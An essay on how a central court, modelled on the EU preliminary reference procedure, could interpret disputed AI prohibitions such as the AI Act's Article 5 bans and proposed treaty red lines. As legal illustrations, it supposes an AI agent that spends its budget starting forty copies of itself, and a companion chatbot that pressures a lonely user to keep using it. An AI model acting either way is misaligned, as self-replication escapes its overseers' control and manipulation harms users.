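# Referring disputed AI prohibitions to one central court: the EU preliminary reference as a model

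## How a reference to a central court works, and which AI prohibitions might need one

A preliminary reference is a question about the meaning or validity of a shared rule that a court sends to a central court, pausing its own case until it gets an answer. The European Union has used this procedure for some seventy years. Courts in 27 member states apply EU law, and a court that is unsure what an EU rule means can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, whose answer then applies in all 27. Since February 2025, EU law has banned certain uses of artificial intelligence outright, and courts can refer questions about those bans too. People who work on AI policy call such bans red lines, and some want governments to agree on a global set. A treaty that did this would need a way to settle what its words mean, and the EU procedure is the obvious one to study.

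A reference to a central court addresses a problem that can easily arise, in which national authorities interpret the same EU rule differently. EU law bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. *Prohibited practices*, an online guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists software that monitors students' attention as an example of what the ban covers, but says that detecting physical states such as fatigue falls outside it. Suppose a product for call centres watches employees through a webcam and gives each of them an alertness score. The authority in one country decides that alertness is a kind of attention and orders the product off the market. The authority in a neighbouring country decides that alertness is just the absence of fatigue, so the company continues to sell it there. This example is invented, but the wording of the ban does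 not rule it out.

### From a national dispute to an answer from Luxembourg

Say the company challenges the order before an administrative court in the first country. The judges find that the outcome depends on the meaning of one word. They pause the case and send a question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, such as whether "emotions" covers a state of alertness that a system infers from a worker's face.

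*Tips and recommendations on a preliminary reference* (Klages, 2025), a training talk by a lawyer who works at the Court, describes what happens next. Translators put the request into all the official languages, and a specialist in the law of the country it came from prepares a first analysis. The Registrar notifies the parties, every member state, the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the institution that adopted the disputed act. They all have two months to send written observations. The Polish or French government may therefore argue about the meaning of a word in a dispute between a company and a foreign regulator. This is reasonable, because its own courts will have to follow the answer.

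One judge, the judge-rapporteur, drafts a report on the facts, the law and the steps to take, and a general meeting of the whole Court decides how to proceed. The Court may hold a hearing. An Advocate General, who is a member of the Court, may also give an opinion proposing a solution, which does not bind the judges. The judges then deliberate and rule on what the word means. The national court then resumes its case and decides whether the order against the company stands.

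The legal basis for these references is Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers questions about the interpretation of the EU's Treaties and about the interpretation or validity of acts of EU institutions, including the law that contains the AI bans. Any court or tribunal of a member state may refer such a question if it considers that it needs the answer to give judgment. A court whose decision cannot be appealed under national law must do so, apart from some exceptions in the Court of Justice's case law.

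The company cannot appeal to the Court of Justice after losing at home, and the Court cannot quash the national judgment. The European Parliament's *Preliminary reference procedure* lists the purposes as helping national courts with EU law, making its application uniform, and adding a way to check the institutions' acts against the Treaties. Uniform application matters most for AI bans. In *A Constructive Dialogue*, the Court's President, Lenaerts (2026), explains that an answer also has authority in every other case, in any member state, where the same rule applies. The authority in the neighbouring member state would therefore have to give up its reading too, even though it took no part in the alertness case.

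Lenaerts also concedes that the Court, though it has jurisdiction over all questions about EU law, depends on national courts for the opportunity to rule. This matters for treaty drafters because if nobody litigates a ban, or if the judges who hear the case have no doubt about what it means, regulators can apply different interpretations of it for years without an authoritative ruling.

### Interpreting a rule and applying it

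Officially, the Court of Justice interprets a rule by explaining what it means, and the national court applies it by deciding whether the facts of the case fall under it. *The law and facts of the preliminary reference procedure* (Passalacqua and Costamagna, 2023) argues that the line between interpretation and application is far less firm in practice, and uses a classification by the legal scholar Takis Tridimas to show how much the Court's answers vary.

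Some of the Court's answers are so specific that the national judge has almost nothing left to decide. Tridimas calls these outcome cases. For the call-centre product, the Court would rule that software scoring employees' alertness from their faces does infer emotions. In guidance cases, the Court gives the national court criteria to apply, such as whether the score tracks a bodily condition or an attitude to the work. In deference cases, it answers in general terms and lets the national judge define the issue. For example, it might rule that "emotions" has a broad meaning in view of the aim of protecting workers.

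The drafter of an AI treaty would care a good deal about how specific the court's answer is. A very specific answer settles the dispute for one product everywhere, but perhaps not for its next version. A very general one could leave the two authorities still disagreeing, with each citing the judgment in support of its own position.

The Court has sometimes gone a long way towards applying the law itself. In *Grundig Italiana*, it held that the 90-day transitional period in Italian legislation was too short and set the right length at six months. Facts can also influence the Court's interpretation without anyone saying so. In *Dano*, a Romanian woman claimed social benefits in Germany, and the Court emphasised her missing school certificate, her limited German and the lack of any sign that she had looked for a job. Passalacqua and Costamagna think that this description prepared the way for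 the strict reading that followed. In an AI case, judges may well read "emotions" differently if the product is described as a camera that measures how far eyelids droop than if it is described as a supervisor that never stops watching faces, though both descriptions could fit the same product.

Governments that accept a central court on the understanding that it will "only interpret" may later find their own laws tested through it. The states that founded the European Community did not intend references to be used this way. Passalacqua and Costamagna recount how governments resisted this use from the 1963 judgment in *Van Gend en Loos* onwards, and how the Court held to it. Today a large share of the questions referred are, in substance, about whether a national law is compatible with EU law.

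### What the EU bans, and who enforces the bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits certain practices rather than the underlying technology. A company may not place certain systems on the market, put them into service or use them in the ways the Article describes. Eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. In July 2026 the EU's legislators passed an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which extended the bans to sexual images of real people without their consent and to child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the addition as a ninth prohibition, while the legal text, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has two new points, (ba) and (bb).

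The table gives each ban in outline, with some wording from it that two careful readers could take differently.

| Point of Article 5(1) | Banned practice, in outline | Wording open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulation or deception that distorts behaviour and is likely to cause harm | "purposefully manipulative", "significant harm" |
| (b) | Exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or circumstances | "specific social or economic situation" |
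| (ba) | Realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without consent | "intimate parts", "realistic" |
| (bb) | Child sexual abuse material | a defence that depends on national law |
| (c) | Social scoring that leads to unfair treatment | "unjustified or disproportionate" |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | "solely" |
| (e) | Building face databases by scraping the internet or CCTV | "untargeted" |
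| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | "emotions", "medical or safety reasons" |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, beliefs or sexual orientation | "deduce or infer" |
| (h) | Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions | "strictly necessary" |

Breaching a prohibition can cost a company up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so companies have a strong reason to dispute the meaning of even a single word.

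Disputes over the AI Act's prohibitions will mostly be with national regulators. Each member state appoints one or more market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so for the EU's own institutions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how member states divide the work. In France, the data protection authority, the CNIL, handles the prohibitions in points (d) to (h), while the broadcasting regulator and the consumer protection directorate share (a) and (b). Ireland's draft law divides the work among the central bank, the workplace relations body, the media regulator and the data protection commission. The Forum expects this to lead to fragmented application, and these examples suggest that could happen even within one country. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expands the enforcement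 role of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and this should centralise enforcement a little.

Much of this system was not yet in place in mid-2026. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, reported in June that only eight member states had designated an authority. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that the authority had no power to enforce the Act until the national parliament passed a law. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025 as the date on which enforcement could begin, whereas the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026. The dates probably differ because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect on the earlier date and its chapter on market surveillance on the later one.

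When the Forum wrote in early 2026, no authority had announced any action under Article 5. References about the bans are most likely to come from companies contesting an order or a fine, so none had yet arisen that way. Questions about AI have, however, begun to reach the Court of Justice from other kinds of dispute.

### Why the Commission's guidelines do not settle the matter

The Commission published guidelines on the original eight bans on 4 February 2025, with many worked examples. National regulators rely on them, and the Bundesnetzagentur bases its whole overview on them. They probably prevent many disagreements, but they are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in them that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice. The legislators asked the Commission to explain the bans without giving it the power to define them, and a national judge who finds the Commission's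 reading unconvincing may depart from it.

A judge might need to refer at least one question, which is whether the Act covers in-house development. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service. However, the Commission's guidelines interpret "putting into service" to include in-house development, which the Future of Privacy Forum points out is hard to reconcile with the exclusion. If a company built a social scoring system and never released it, its lawyers would cite the exclusion and the regulator would cite the guidelines. Only the Court of Justice could settle the question for the whole EU.

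Amending Article 5 is slow by comparison. The Commission can adjust the Act's list of high-risk uses by itself, within limits, but its 2026 report notes that Article 5 can change only through legislation. Most of the member states it consulted for that report saw no need to change the list of bans, and said they had too little practical experience to judge how well the bans worked. The legislators extended that list seven weeks after the report came out, which shows that it can happen when political pressure is strong enough. But Parliament and the member states seem very unlikely to reopen the Act to say whether alertness is an emotion.

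The newest ban, on AI apps that create sexual images without consent, does not even have final guidance yet. It took effect on 2 December 2026, and the Commission's consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Where the wording lets readers part ways

Almost everyone is against manipulation, but few would agree on what counts as "manipulative". A companion chatbot might tell a lonely user how much it will miss them each time they try to log off. Is that a purposefully manipulative technique, or the character the user signed up for? If the user now spends four hours a night on the app and has stopped seeing friends, is that significant harm?

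The Bundesnetzagentur splits this ban into four conditions, all of which must hold: someone markets or uses an AI system; the system deploys subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques; these have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour; and they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Suppose two authorities agree on each condition nine times in ten, independently of the other conditions. They will agree on all four only about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). The nine in ten is hypothetical, and a disagreement over one condition doesn't affect the outcome when another plainly fails. Still, a ban with several vague conditions will tend to produce more disagreement than any one of them would alone.

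The nudification ban is vague in a different way. Under the amended text, a provider whose system was never meant to produce such images still breaks the law if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. What counts as adequate will change as the technology does, so the same authority could in good faith reach different views in January and June. The official from Luxembourg told Soares that the ban was "not a strict prohibition".

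Culture also affects what counts as intimate. Critics whom Soares interviewed said that people differ on this, and one of them raised AI images that show Muslim women without their hijabs. The final text refers to "intimate parts", so hair is unlikely to count, but that is a guess about how a court would rule.

A central court cannot remove every difference in how a prohibition applies across countries, because legislators sometimes write those differences into the law. For example, the ban on child sexual abuse material makes an exception where a certain defence applies under national law. The Court of Justice could rule on what the exception means, but outcomes might still legitimately differ between countries.

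### No treaty and nobody to ask

Outside the EU, a central court would have much less to interpret. At the UN in September 2025, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter whose signatories include Nobel laureates. It called for governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, but as of early December 2026 no such global treaty exists.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires its parties to assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it lists no bans of its own and has no court. Parties that disagree about its meaning have to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means, and they can take it to a conference of the parties. The European Court of Human Rights,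 which also belongs to the Council of Europe, rules on a different treaty.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called in September 2026 for agreed international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Secretary-General António Guterres wants a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*).

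President Trump, by contrast, told the General Assembly in September that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States would presumably object even more strongly to a court that could issue binding rulings. Progress on autonomous weapons, where the case for a ban is much older, gives little reason to expect quick agreement. In late September, ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating a treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

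A world treaty would also have to cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Act excludes these systems, and a treaty that did the same would miss much of what worries its supporters. But disputes about the meaning of a treaty that covered them would involve governments' own programmes, and governments would want to keep some details of those programmes secret from any court that asked for them.

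One red line campaigners have proposed would stop AI systems from copying themselves without human permission. This is usually called autonomous replication, and it has no settled legal definition. Suppose a treaty banned "autonomous replication" without defining it, and an AI agent that had been given a job and a budget rented more servers and started forty copies of itself. One state's regulator could say that the agent replicated forty times without human approval. Another could say that the operator approved the copies by providing the budget, so the replication wasn't autonomous. A third could say that replication means copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and that the agent only opened forty more sessions of a model that stayed on its developer's machines.

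Each of these readings is defensible. The regulators disagree about what a copy is, whereas people divide over "manipulative" because they disagree about how to treat one another. The home state of the agent's developer would also have a commercial reason to favour one of the two lenient readings. A judge in an EU country facing such a split over an EU rule could pause the case and ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Under the imagined treaty, the judge would have to choose a reading alone unless the drafters had named a court to answer such questions.

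## Choosing the court that answers

National judges cannot refer questions to the International Court of Justice in The Hague, though a judge who had to decide whether forty copies of an AI agent amount to "autonomous replication" would probably think of it first. It already exists, every UN member is a party to its Statute, and much of its work is interpreting treaties.

### The International Court of Justice

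Under Article 34 of its Statute, the International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states. It also gives advisory opinions, which answer legal questions but do not formally bind the body that asked. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may request an opinion on any legal question. Other UN organs and specialised agencies need the General Assembly's authorisation, and may ask only about legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities. A national court is neither a UN organ nor a specialised agency, so the Assembly could not authorise one. Adding national courts would require an amendment to the Charter, which any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block by refusing to ratify it.

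Two of the court's judges looked for a way around this. Stephen Schwebel, an American who later became its president, argued in a 1988 article that national courts should be able to request preliminary rulings from The Hague. A UN committee, authorised by the General Assembly, would put the question on the national court's behalf. The UN already had a committee of roughly this kind, a group of member states that from 1955 to 1995 screened complaints about judgments of the UN's staff tribunal and could send them to The Hague for an opinion.

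In 2000, Gilbert Guillaume of France, then president of the International Court of Justice, was worried that the growing number of international courts might interpret the same rules differently. He suggested to the General Assembly that these other courts seek advisory opinions from his court on doubtful points of international law, through the Assembly or the Security Council.

Neither proposal led to any change. Under both, governments would decide which judges' questions went forward, and the government whose AI programme was at issue might be one of them. Rosalyn Higgins, a British judge who later presided over the court, thought Guillaume was trying to restore an old order that states had deliberately left when they created specialised courts. The court's fifteen judges, with a full list of disputes between states, also could not take on hundreds of references a year. And if an opinion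 is only advice, a national judge may choose not to follow it.

The last of these worries has been addressed in practice under the UN's 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities. When the UN and a member state disagree about the convention, the UN requests an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, and both sides accept it as decisive. In the 1990s several Malaysian companies sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN human rights expert, for defamation over a magazine interview, and Malaysian courts let the suits go ahead. The UN's Economic and Social Council asked the court for an opinion. In 1999 the court answered that Cumaraswamy was immune and that Malaysia's government had to pass the opinion on to its courts. This procedure closely resembles a preliminary reference, except that a UN body asked the question instead of the Malaysian judges.

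Drafters of an AI treaty could build on this without amending the Charter. They could create an AI organisation, ask the General Assembly to authorise it to request opinions, and oblige it to forward every question from a national court that meets certain conditions, so that no committee of governments could choose which questions to send. The Assembly gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a similar authorisation in 1957. A short list of prohibitions should produce far fewer questions than the whole of EU law does. Nobody has tried this arrangement, so the case for it rests on reasoning about its design.

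Two rulings from July 1996 suggest caution, though. The World Health Organization had asked the court whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The court refused to answer because the organisation's activities covered the health effects of those weapons, not the lawfulness of their use. An AI organisation would therefore need a broadly worded mandate. On the same day, the court did answer a similar question from the General Assembly, but the judges split seven to seven on the central point and the president's casting vote decided it. The court held that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not say whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. A national judge who received a similar answer about a military AI system would still have to decide the question alone.

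### Borrowing the EU's court

Judges outside the EU can put questions to the Court of Justice if a treaty lets them, and in July 2025 an English judge decided to. The High Court's *BZ, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2025) concerned a woman from Bangladesh who had come to Birmingham in 2021 as a dependant of her son, a Spanish national. She left his home after he abused her. The government then refused her universal credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, because she no longer depended on him. Whether it could refuse her depended on a clause in Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU that protects people who were dependants before the end of 2020.

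Mr Justice Chamberlain thought neither side's reading of the clause was much more plausible than the other's. The government opposed a reference because it considered its own reading clearly correct, but he decided to make one anyway. He reasoned that an appeal was very likely, and that a higher court might then refer the same question after a long delay. He also thought the claimant was unlikely to be the only person in her position.

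A British judge's power to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice comes from Article 158 of the Withdrawal Agreement, which is much narrower than the EU's own procedure. It covers only the part of the agreement on citizens' rights, and only cases that begin within eight years of the end of the transition period on 31 December 2020. British courts don't have to refer questions, but when they do, the answer has the same legal effects in Britain as a preliminary ruling has in a member state.

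Few judges have made such a reference. The Independent Monitoring Authority's *Case Referred To The Court Of Justice For The European Union* (2025) describes the referred case as the first of its kind that the Authority, which oversees these rights in Britain, is aware of. By then, more than half of the eight years had passed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) count 580 references to the Court of Justice that year. Only one, *Crossryn* (C-682/25), came from outside the member states, from the High Court in London. This is almost certainly the same case, since the Court gives invented names to cases with anonymous parties. The Court lists the request under 24 October 2025, three months after the judgment.

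More references may follow. One issue in *BHO, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State*, a dispute about charges for hospital treatment, was whether to make one. According to Monckton Chambers' *Supreme Court grants permission to appeal in Vargova and Molnar*, the UK Supreme Court will be able either to interpret two other articles of the agreement itself or to refer them to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

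Arbitrators have less choice. If an arbitration between the EU and Britain over the Withdrawal Agreement raises a question about a concept or provision of EU law, Article 174 requires the panel to ask the Court of Justice rather than decide the question itself. The Court's ruling binds the panel. Article 322 of the EU's association agreement with Ukraine works in much the same way where Ukraine has undertaken to align its rules with the EU's.

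The EU insists on such clauses because its Court lets courts outside the EU ask it questions only if its answers bind them. In Opinion 1/91, the Court rejected a draft agreement on the European Economic Area, partly because the agreement would have let courts in non-EU countries ask it questions and then ignore the answers.

Switzerland has been stuck for years on which court should answer. The package of agreements that Swiss and EU negotiators completed in December 2024 would send disputes to an arbitral tribunal on which both sides have equal weight. If a dispute raised a question about a concept of EU law and the tribunal needed the answer to decide the case, it would have to ask the Court of Justice and accept the reply. The Swiss People's Party objects to "foreign judges", a phrase with a long history in Swiss politics, and the Court has no Swiss member. Supporters reply that the tribunal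 would decide whether a question is necessary, apply the answer to the facts, and judge whether any countermeasures are proportionate.

That reply holds as long as the Court of Justice supplies criteria and leaves the arbitrators a real decision to make. If the Court's answer is so specific that it settles the dispute, which Tridimas calls an outcome case, the Swiss critics are right in substance.

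Using the EU Court of Justice to interpret AI bans would make sense for countries that chose to adopt the EU's own prohibitions. Britain or Switzerland could agree to apply Article 5 of the AI Act and let its courts ask the Court of Justice what "emotions" means in that article. The United States and China seem very unlikely to agree to any such arrangement.

If the EU joined a world treaty on AI, the Court of Justice would interpret it whether or not the other parties asked it to. Since its 1974 judgment in *Haegeman*, the Court has treated agreements that the EU concludes as part of EU law, so courts in the 27 member states could refer questions about the treaty to it under Article 267. If the drafters named no central court, the most influential interpretation might well come from a court on which most of the parties had no judge. Governments that dislike having a central interpreter should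 probably worry about this more than they do.

### A new tribunal for AI

The drafters could also create a new court. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI for preventing the development of superintelligence, proposes an International AI Tribunal as the judicial arm of a new treaty body. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang takes up a Chinese initiative of July 2025 and argues for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with binding standards. Huang thinks that generalist international bodies lack the technical knowledge AI requires. The organisation would have some mechanism for resolving disputes, but Huang does not specify a court. Military uses would need separate treaties.

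The Institute for Law and AI's *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that would breach a particular treaty. These agents would have to interpret the treaty constantly, and agents working for two rival states could each settle on a defensible reading that happened to favour its own side. To keep their interpretations consistent, the treaty could establish a special tribunal whose judgments all the agents would consult. The tribunal would rule on incidents and could also work through hypothetical cases in advance.

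*Treaty-Following AI* also suggests that the treaty itself give certain terms, such as "self-replication", a special meaning. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules for interpreting treaties, allows this. With a good definition, the judge with the forty copies might not need to make a reference, at least until someone built an agent the drafters had not foreseen.

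A tribunal of this kind would be attractive because its members could know the subject, and only states that had accepted the bans would choose them. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg, is the usual precedent. It interprets a single large convention, and one of its chambers gives advisory opinions to the body that regulates deep-seabed mining.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has received only a few dozen cases since it opened in 1996. An AI tribunal could easily have fewer, and good judges may not want to spend nine years waiting for cases. Attaching a specialised chamber to an existing court would be cheaper, but the International Court of Justice set one up for environmental disputes in 1993 and gave it up in 2006 because no state had ever used it. Preliminary references might do better, since they come from litigation in national courts and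 do not depend on one government deciding to sue another. Even so, it would be sensible to start with part-time judges.

### Leaving it to governments or experts

Arms control treaties tend to send disputes about their meaning to governments first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, has followed that tradition in its draft treaty, which it has produced in two versions. MIRI uses "superintelligence" to mean AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

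Article XI of the earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets out the procedure. A state that suspects another of a breach, or finds a situation ambiguous, notifies it. The other state has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If that fails, the complaint can go to an Executive Council of 15 states: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten that the parties elect for two-year terms. The Council decides by majority. If it finds a violation, it can demand that a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes.

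The revised text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), keeps nearly all of Article XI but shrinks the Council. At first the Council would have two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus. If China complained that an American laboratory had trained a model above the permitted size, a finding against the United States would need the American vote, because neither the article on the Council nor the one on disputes requires members to recuse themselves from their own cases.

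MIRI argues that no agreement can work without both powers, and that they will have an outsized say whatever the text provides. That is probably true when it comes to whether the treaty exists. But leaving the two powers to settle what the treaty means works only when they already agree. MIRI accepts that no treaty can stop a state from taking protective action it considers necessary, so in the worst case a disagreement about a definition could end in an air strike.

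The drafts reduce the need for an interpreter by banning training runs above a set amount of computation, 10^24 operations. MIRI points out that numerical caps prevent disputes about qualitative language. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the treaty presumes that it was aiming for superintelligence, so nobody has to prove that the project would have produced it. Such rules work for computation because people can count it, but there is no comparable unit for manipulation or for how much independence makes a replication autonomous.

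MIRI came surprisingly close to inventing a reference procedure for the rules it could not express in numbers. Its earlier draft bans some kinds of AI research, restricts others, and has a technical division answer questions about where the boundaries lie. Governments, organisations and individual researchers may all ask. An engineer who wanted to know whether a new training method was legal could get an answer from specialists without going to court or waiting for somebody to bring a prosecution.

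The problem is that the division that explains the definitions can also propose changes to them. In urgent cases, the treaty body's director-general can put a change into effect at once for 30 days, after which the Council has to approve it. Ten of the Council's 15 members make a quorum, and a majority of those voting is enough, so six governments could redraw a research ban for every party. The need for speed may justify this when the technology changes every month. But an engineer who asks what the rule is has reason to want an answer from someone who cannot also change it. Political bodies do sometimes interpret law for courts, as a committee of China's legislature does for Hong Kong, but that arrangement is awkward for a treaty between rivals.

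A technical office could give provisional answers that people could rely on until a court decided otherwise, and the central court would have the final say on what a prohibition means. Developers would get guidance quickly, and governments would not have to trust that the office always stayed within its powers.

### Why anyone should accept its rulings

Whichever body the drafters choose, a small group of people will define a prohibition for whole countries. Critics will ask who appointed them and what governments can do about a wrong decision. The existing and proposed bodies differ greatly on both points.

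| Body | Who chooses its members | How governments can override its reading |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | General Assembly and Security Council, voting separately | Agree on another reading, or amend the treaty in question |
| Court of Justice (EU) | The 27 member governments, by common accord | Pass new legislation; for the EU Treaties, an amendment that all 27 ratify |
| Law of the sea tribunal | Parties to the convention, by a two-thirds majority | Agree on another reading, or amend the convention |
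| World Trade Organization's Appellate Body | All members, by consensus | A three-quarters majority adopts a binding interpretation |
| Executive Council, MIRI's earlier draft | Five permanent seats; the parties elect ten more | An amendment that no party rejects |
| Executive Council, MIRI's revised draft | United States and China at first | An amendment on which Council members agree |

#### Appointments

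A government that can block appointments to a court can stop it from working, as the United States did with the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. The United States had complained for years that the Appellate Body was making up obligations that WTO members had never accepted. From 2017 it blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. An AI treaty could avoid this by electing judges by majority and keeping each one in office until a successor arrives. No state has a veto over elections to the International Court of Justice, and in 2017 Britain lost its seat there despite being a permanent member of the Security Council.

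Under majority voting, however, the few states with the most advanced AI could end up with no judge they trust. Reserving some seats for them would make the court less equal, but it would also make states more likely to create it. This is an unattractive compromise, though the UN is built on a similar one.

#### Technical knowledge

Huang objects to generalist bodies because a judge who can't tell a copy of a model's weights from a new session of the same model should not define replication. The objection applies to the Court of Justice as much as to the court in The Hague. The EU procedure partly answers it, since the referring court establishes the facts, with evidence from both sides, before it asks a question. But the court that defines replication would still need technical knowledge, because what counts as a copy depends on how the technology works.

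A better answer is Article 289 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which a court hearing a technical dispute may choose at least two scientific experts to sit with the judges, without a vote. The International Court of Justice may also appoint experts, and did so to assess damage from the war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The experts should work in the open. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, two dissenting judges criticised the International Court's habit of consulting experts privately, since the parties could not respond to advice they never saw.

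Finding independent experts on the most advanced AI would be harder than finding independent hydrologists. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a 2025 estimate by David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. Understanding such a model takes less expertise than building one, so the pool of possible advisers is larger. Many of them will still have worked for a company with an interest in the answer, and the court should make them disclose that work.

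#### Law that no legislature voted for

A court that interprets law can end up making it. In *Grundig Italiana*, the court set a six-month period that no parliament had voted for. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges the same danger for an AI tribunal, whose rulings might drift so far from what the states intended that some of them withdraw. The treaty that founded the World Trade Organization reserved authoritative interpretation to representatives of the members, but the organization's panels and Appellate Body came to play a large part in interpreting it.

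The usual defence of a central court is that governments chose the vague words and somebody has to interpret them. Without one, a regulator, a national judge or a company's lawyers will do it, and people in other countries did not vote for any of them either. This is a sound reason to have an interpreter, but not to let it interpret boldly. A treaty could require the court to answer only the question before it and to give reasons that a legislature can dispute.

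Some drafters would go further and instruct the court to prefer the narrower reading of any ban that carries heavy penalties. Criminal courts often do something similar, and companies would welcome it. The rule may be right for a ban on deceptive chatbots, but it could be terrible for a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe, because developers would learn to build whatever the narrower reading allowed.

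#### Correcting a ruling

Judges are easier to accept when governments can overrule them. The Vienna Convention requires a treaty's interpreters to take into account any later agreement between the parties about its meaning, so the parties can correct a court without formally amending the treaty. Canada, Mexico and the United States did this in 2001, after arbitrators had been interpreting a promise of "fair and equitable treatment" for foreign investors more broadly than the three governments liked. Their trade ministers issued a binding note that narrowed that interpretation.

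A binding interpretation is easier to adopt when fewer governments must agree. Three ministers could adopt one in a meeting. The World Trade Organization's members, who need a three-quarters majority, have never adopted one, and the United States could press its complaints about the Appellate Body only through the appointments process. An AI treaty with many parties would need a voting threshold they could reach.

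Governments can also abuse the power of correction. The ministers issued their 2001 note while investors' claims against the ministers' own governments were still pending, which looked to some arbitrators like a defendant rewriting the rules. A treaty could prevent that by applying corrections only to later cases. It could also require a larger majority to narrow a red line than to widen one, so that the leading AI powers could not easily loosen a ban that had begun to cost them money. The drawback is that governments considering joining would have to accept a ban that is more likely to grow than to shrink.

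## Deciding who may ask: courts, regulators or companies

Officials at a market surveillance authority will often be the first to question what an AI ban means, but EU law does not let them ask the Court of Justice. Article 267 reserves that right for a "court or tribunal of a Member State". The Treaty does not define this phrase, so the Court decides which bodies qualify, and it has refused references from a tax tribunal and two competition authorities. The drafters of an AI treaty would also have to decide which bodies may ask. If they allowed too few, some disputes about a prohibition would never get an answer.

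### What counts as a court

A national body can make a reference even if it is not called a court. The Court of Justice's *Dorsch Consult Ingenieurgesellschaft mbH and Bundesbaugesellschaft Berlin mbH* (1997) began with a question from a German board that reviewed the award of public contracts. The Court considered whether the board was established by legislation, was permanent, had compulsory jurisdiction, heard both sides, applied rules of law and was independent, and concluded that it could make the reference. Most of these factors go back to a 1966 case, but lawyers usually name them after *Dorsch Consult*.

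The Court is flexible about some of the factors. In the German case, it accepted that a body need not always hear both sides to count as a court. It is much stricter about independence, and increasingly so. The clearest example is *Proceedings brought by Banco de Santander SA* (2020), in which Spain's Central Tax Tribunal asked about EU decisions on a tax break the bank had used. In 2000 the Court had accepted Spanish tax tribunals as courts because they were separate from the departments that collected the tax. In 2020 it had no doubt that the Central Tax Tribunal met the other factors, but rejected it for lack of independence.

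Independence has an external and an internal side. Externally, nobody may give the members instructions or put pressure on them, so they need more protection against dismissal than ordinary employment law gives a civil servant. The Spanish government appointed the tribunal's members on the finance minister's proposal and could remove them in the same way. Internally, the members must have no stake in who wins. The ministry's head of taxation could appeal against the tribunal's rulings and then sat on the eight-member panel that heard the appeal.

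The Court took much of this standard from cases about threats to judges, including one about Poland's Supreme Court. *Saving judicial independence* describes the Spanish ruling as an apparent move towards a single standard of independence, both for bodies that want to refer questions and for the courts that EU countries must provide. The standard makes sense for judges, but it also excludes specialised bodies that governments never designed as courts, although their questions may be just as good.

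Such bodies can still qualify if their members have enough protection. For example, Lenaerts notes that in 2023 the Court accepted a Romanian council that resolves disputes over public contracts. Its members win their posts in open competition and can lose them only for serious misconduct, and a court can review any removal.

### Why regulators fail the test

In January 2003, Greece's competition authority asked the Court whether the drug company GlaxoSmithKline had abused a dominant position when it stopped meeting Greek wholesalers' orders in full. The company said that the wholesalers' exports were causing shortages in Greece. Many of the medicines were going to Britain, where prices were much higher. CMS's *Syfait case* reports that the Advocate General thought, after some hesitation, that the authority was enough like a court to ask the question.

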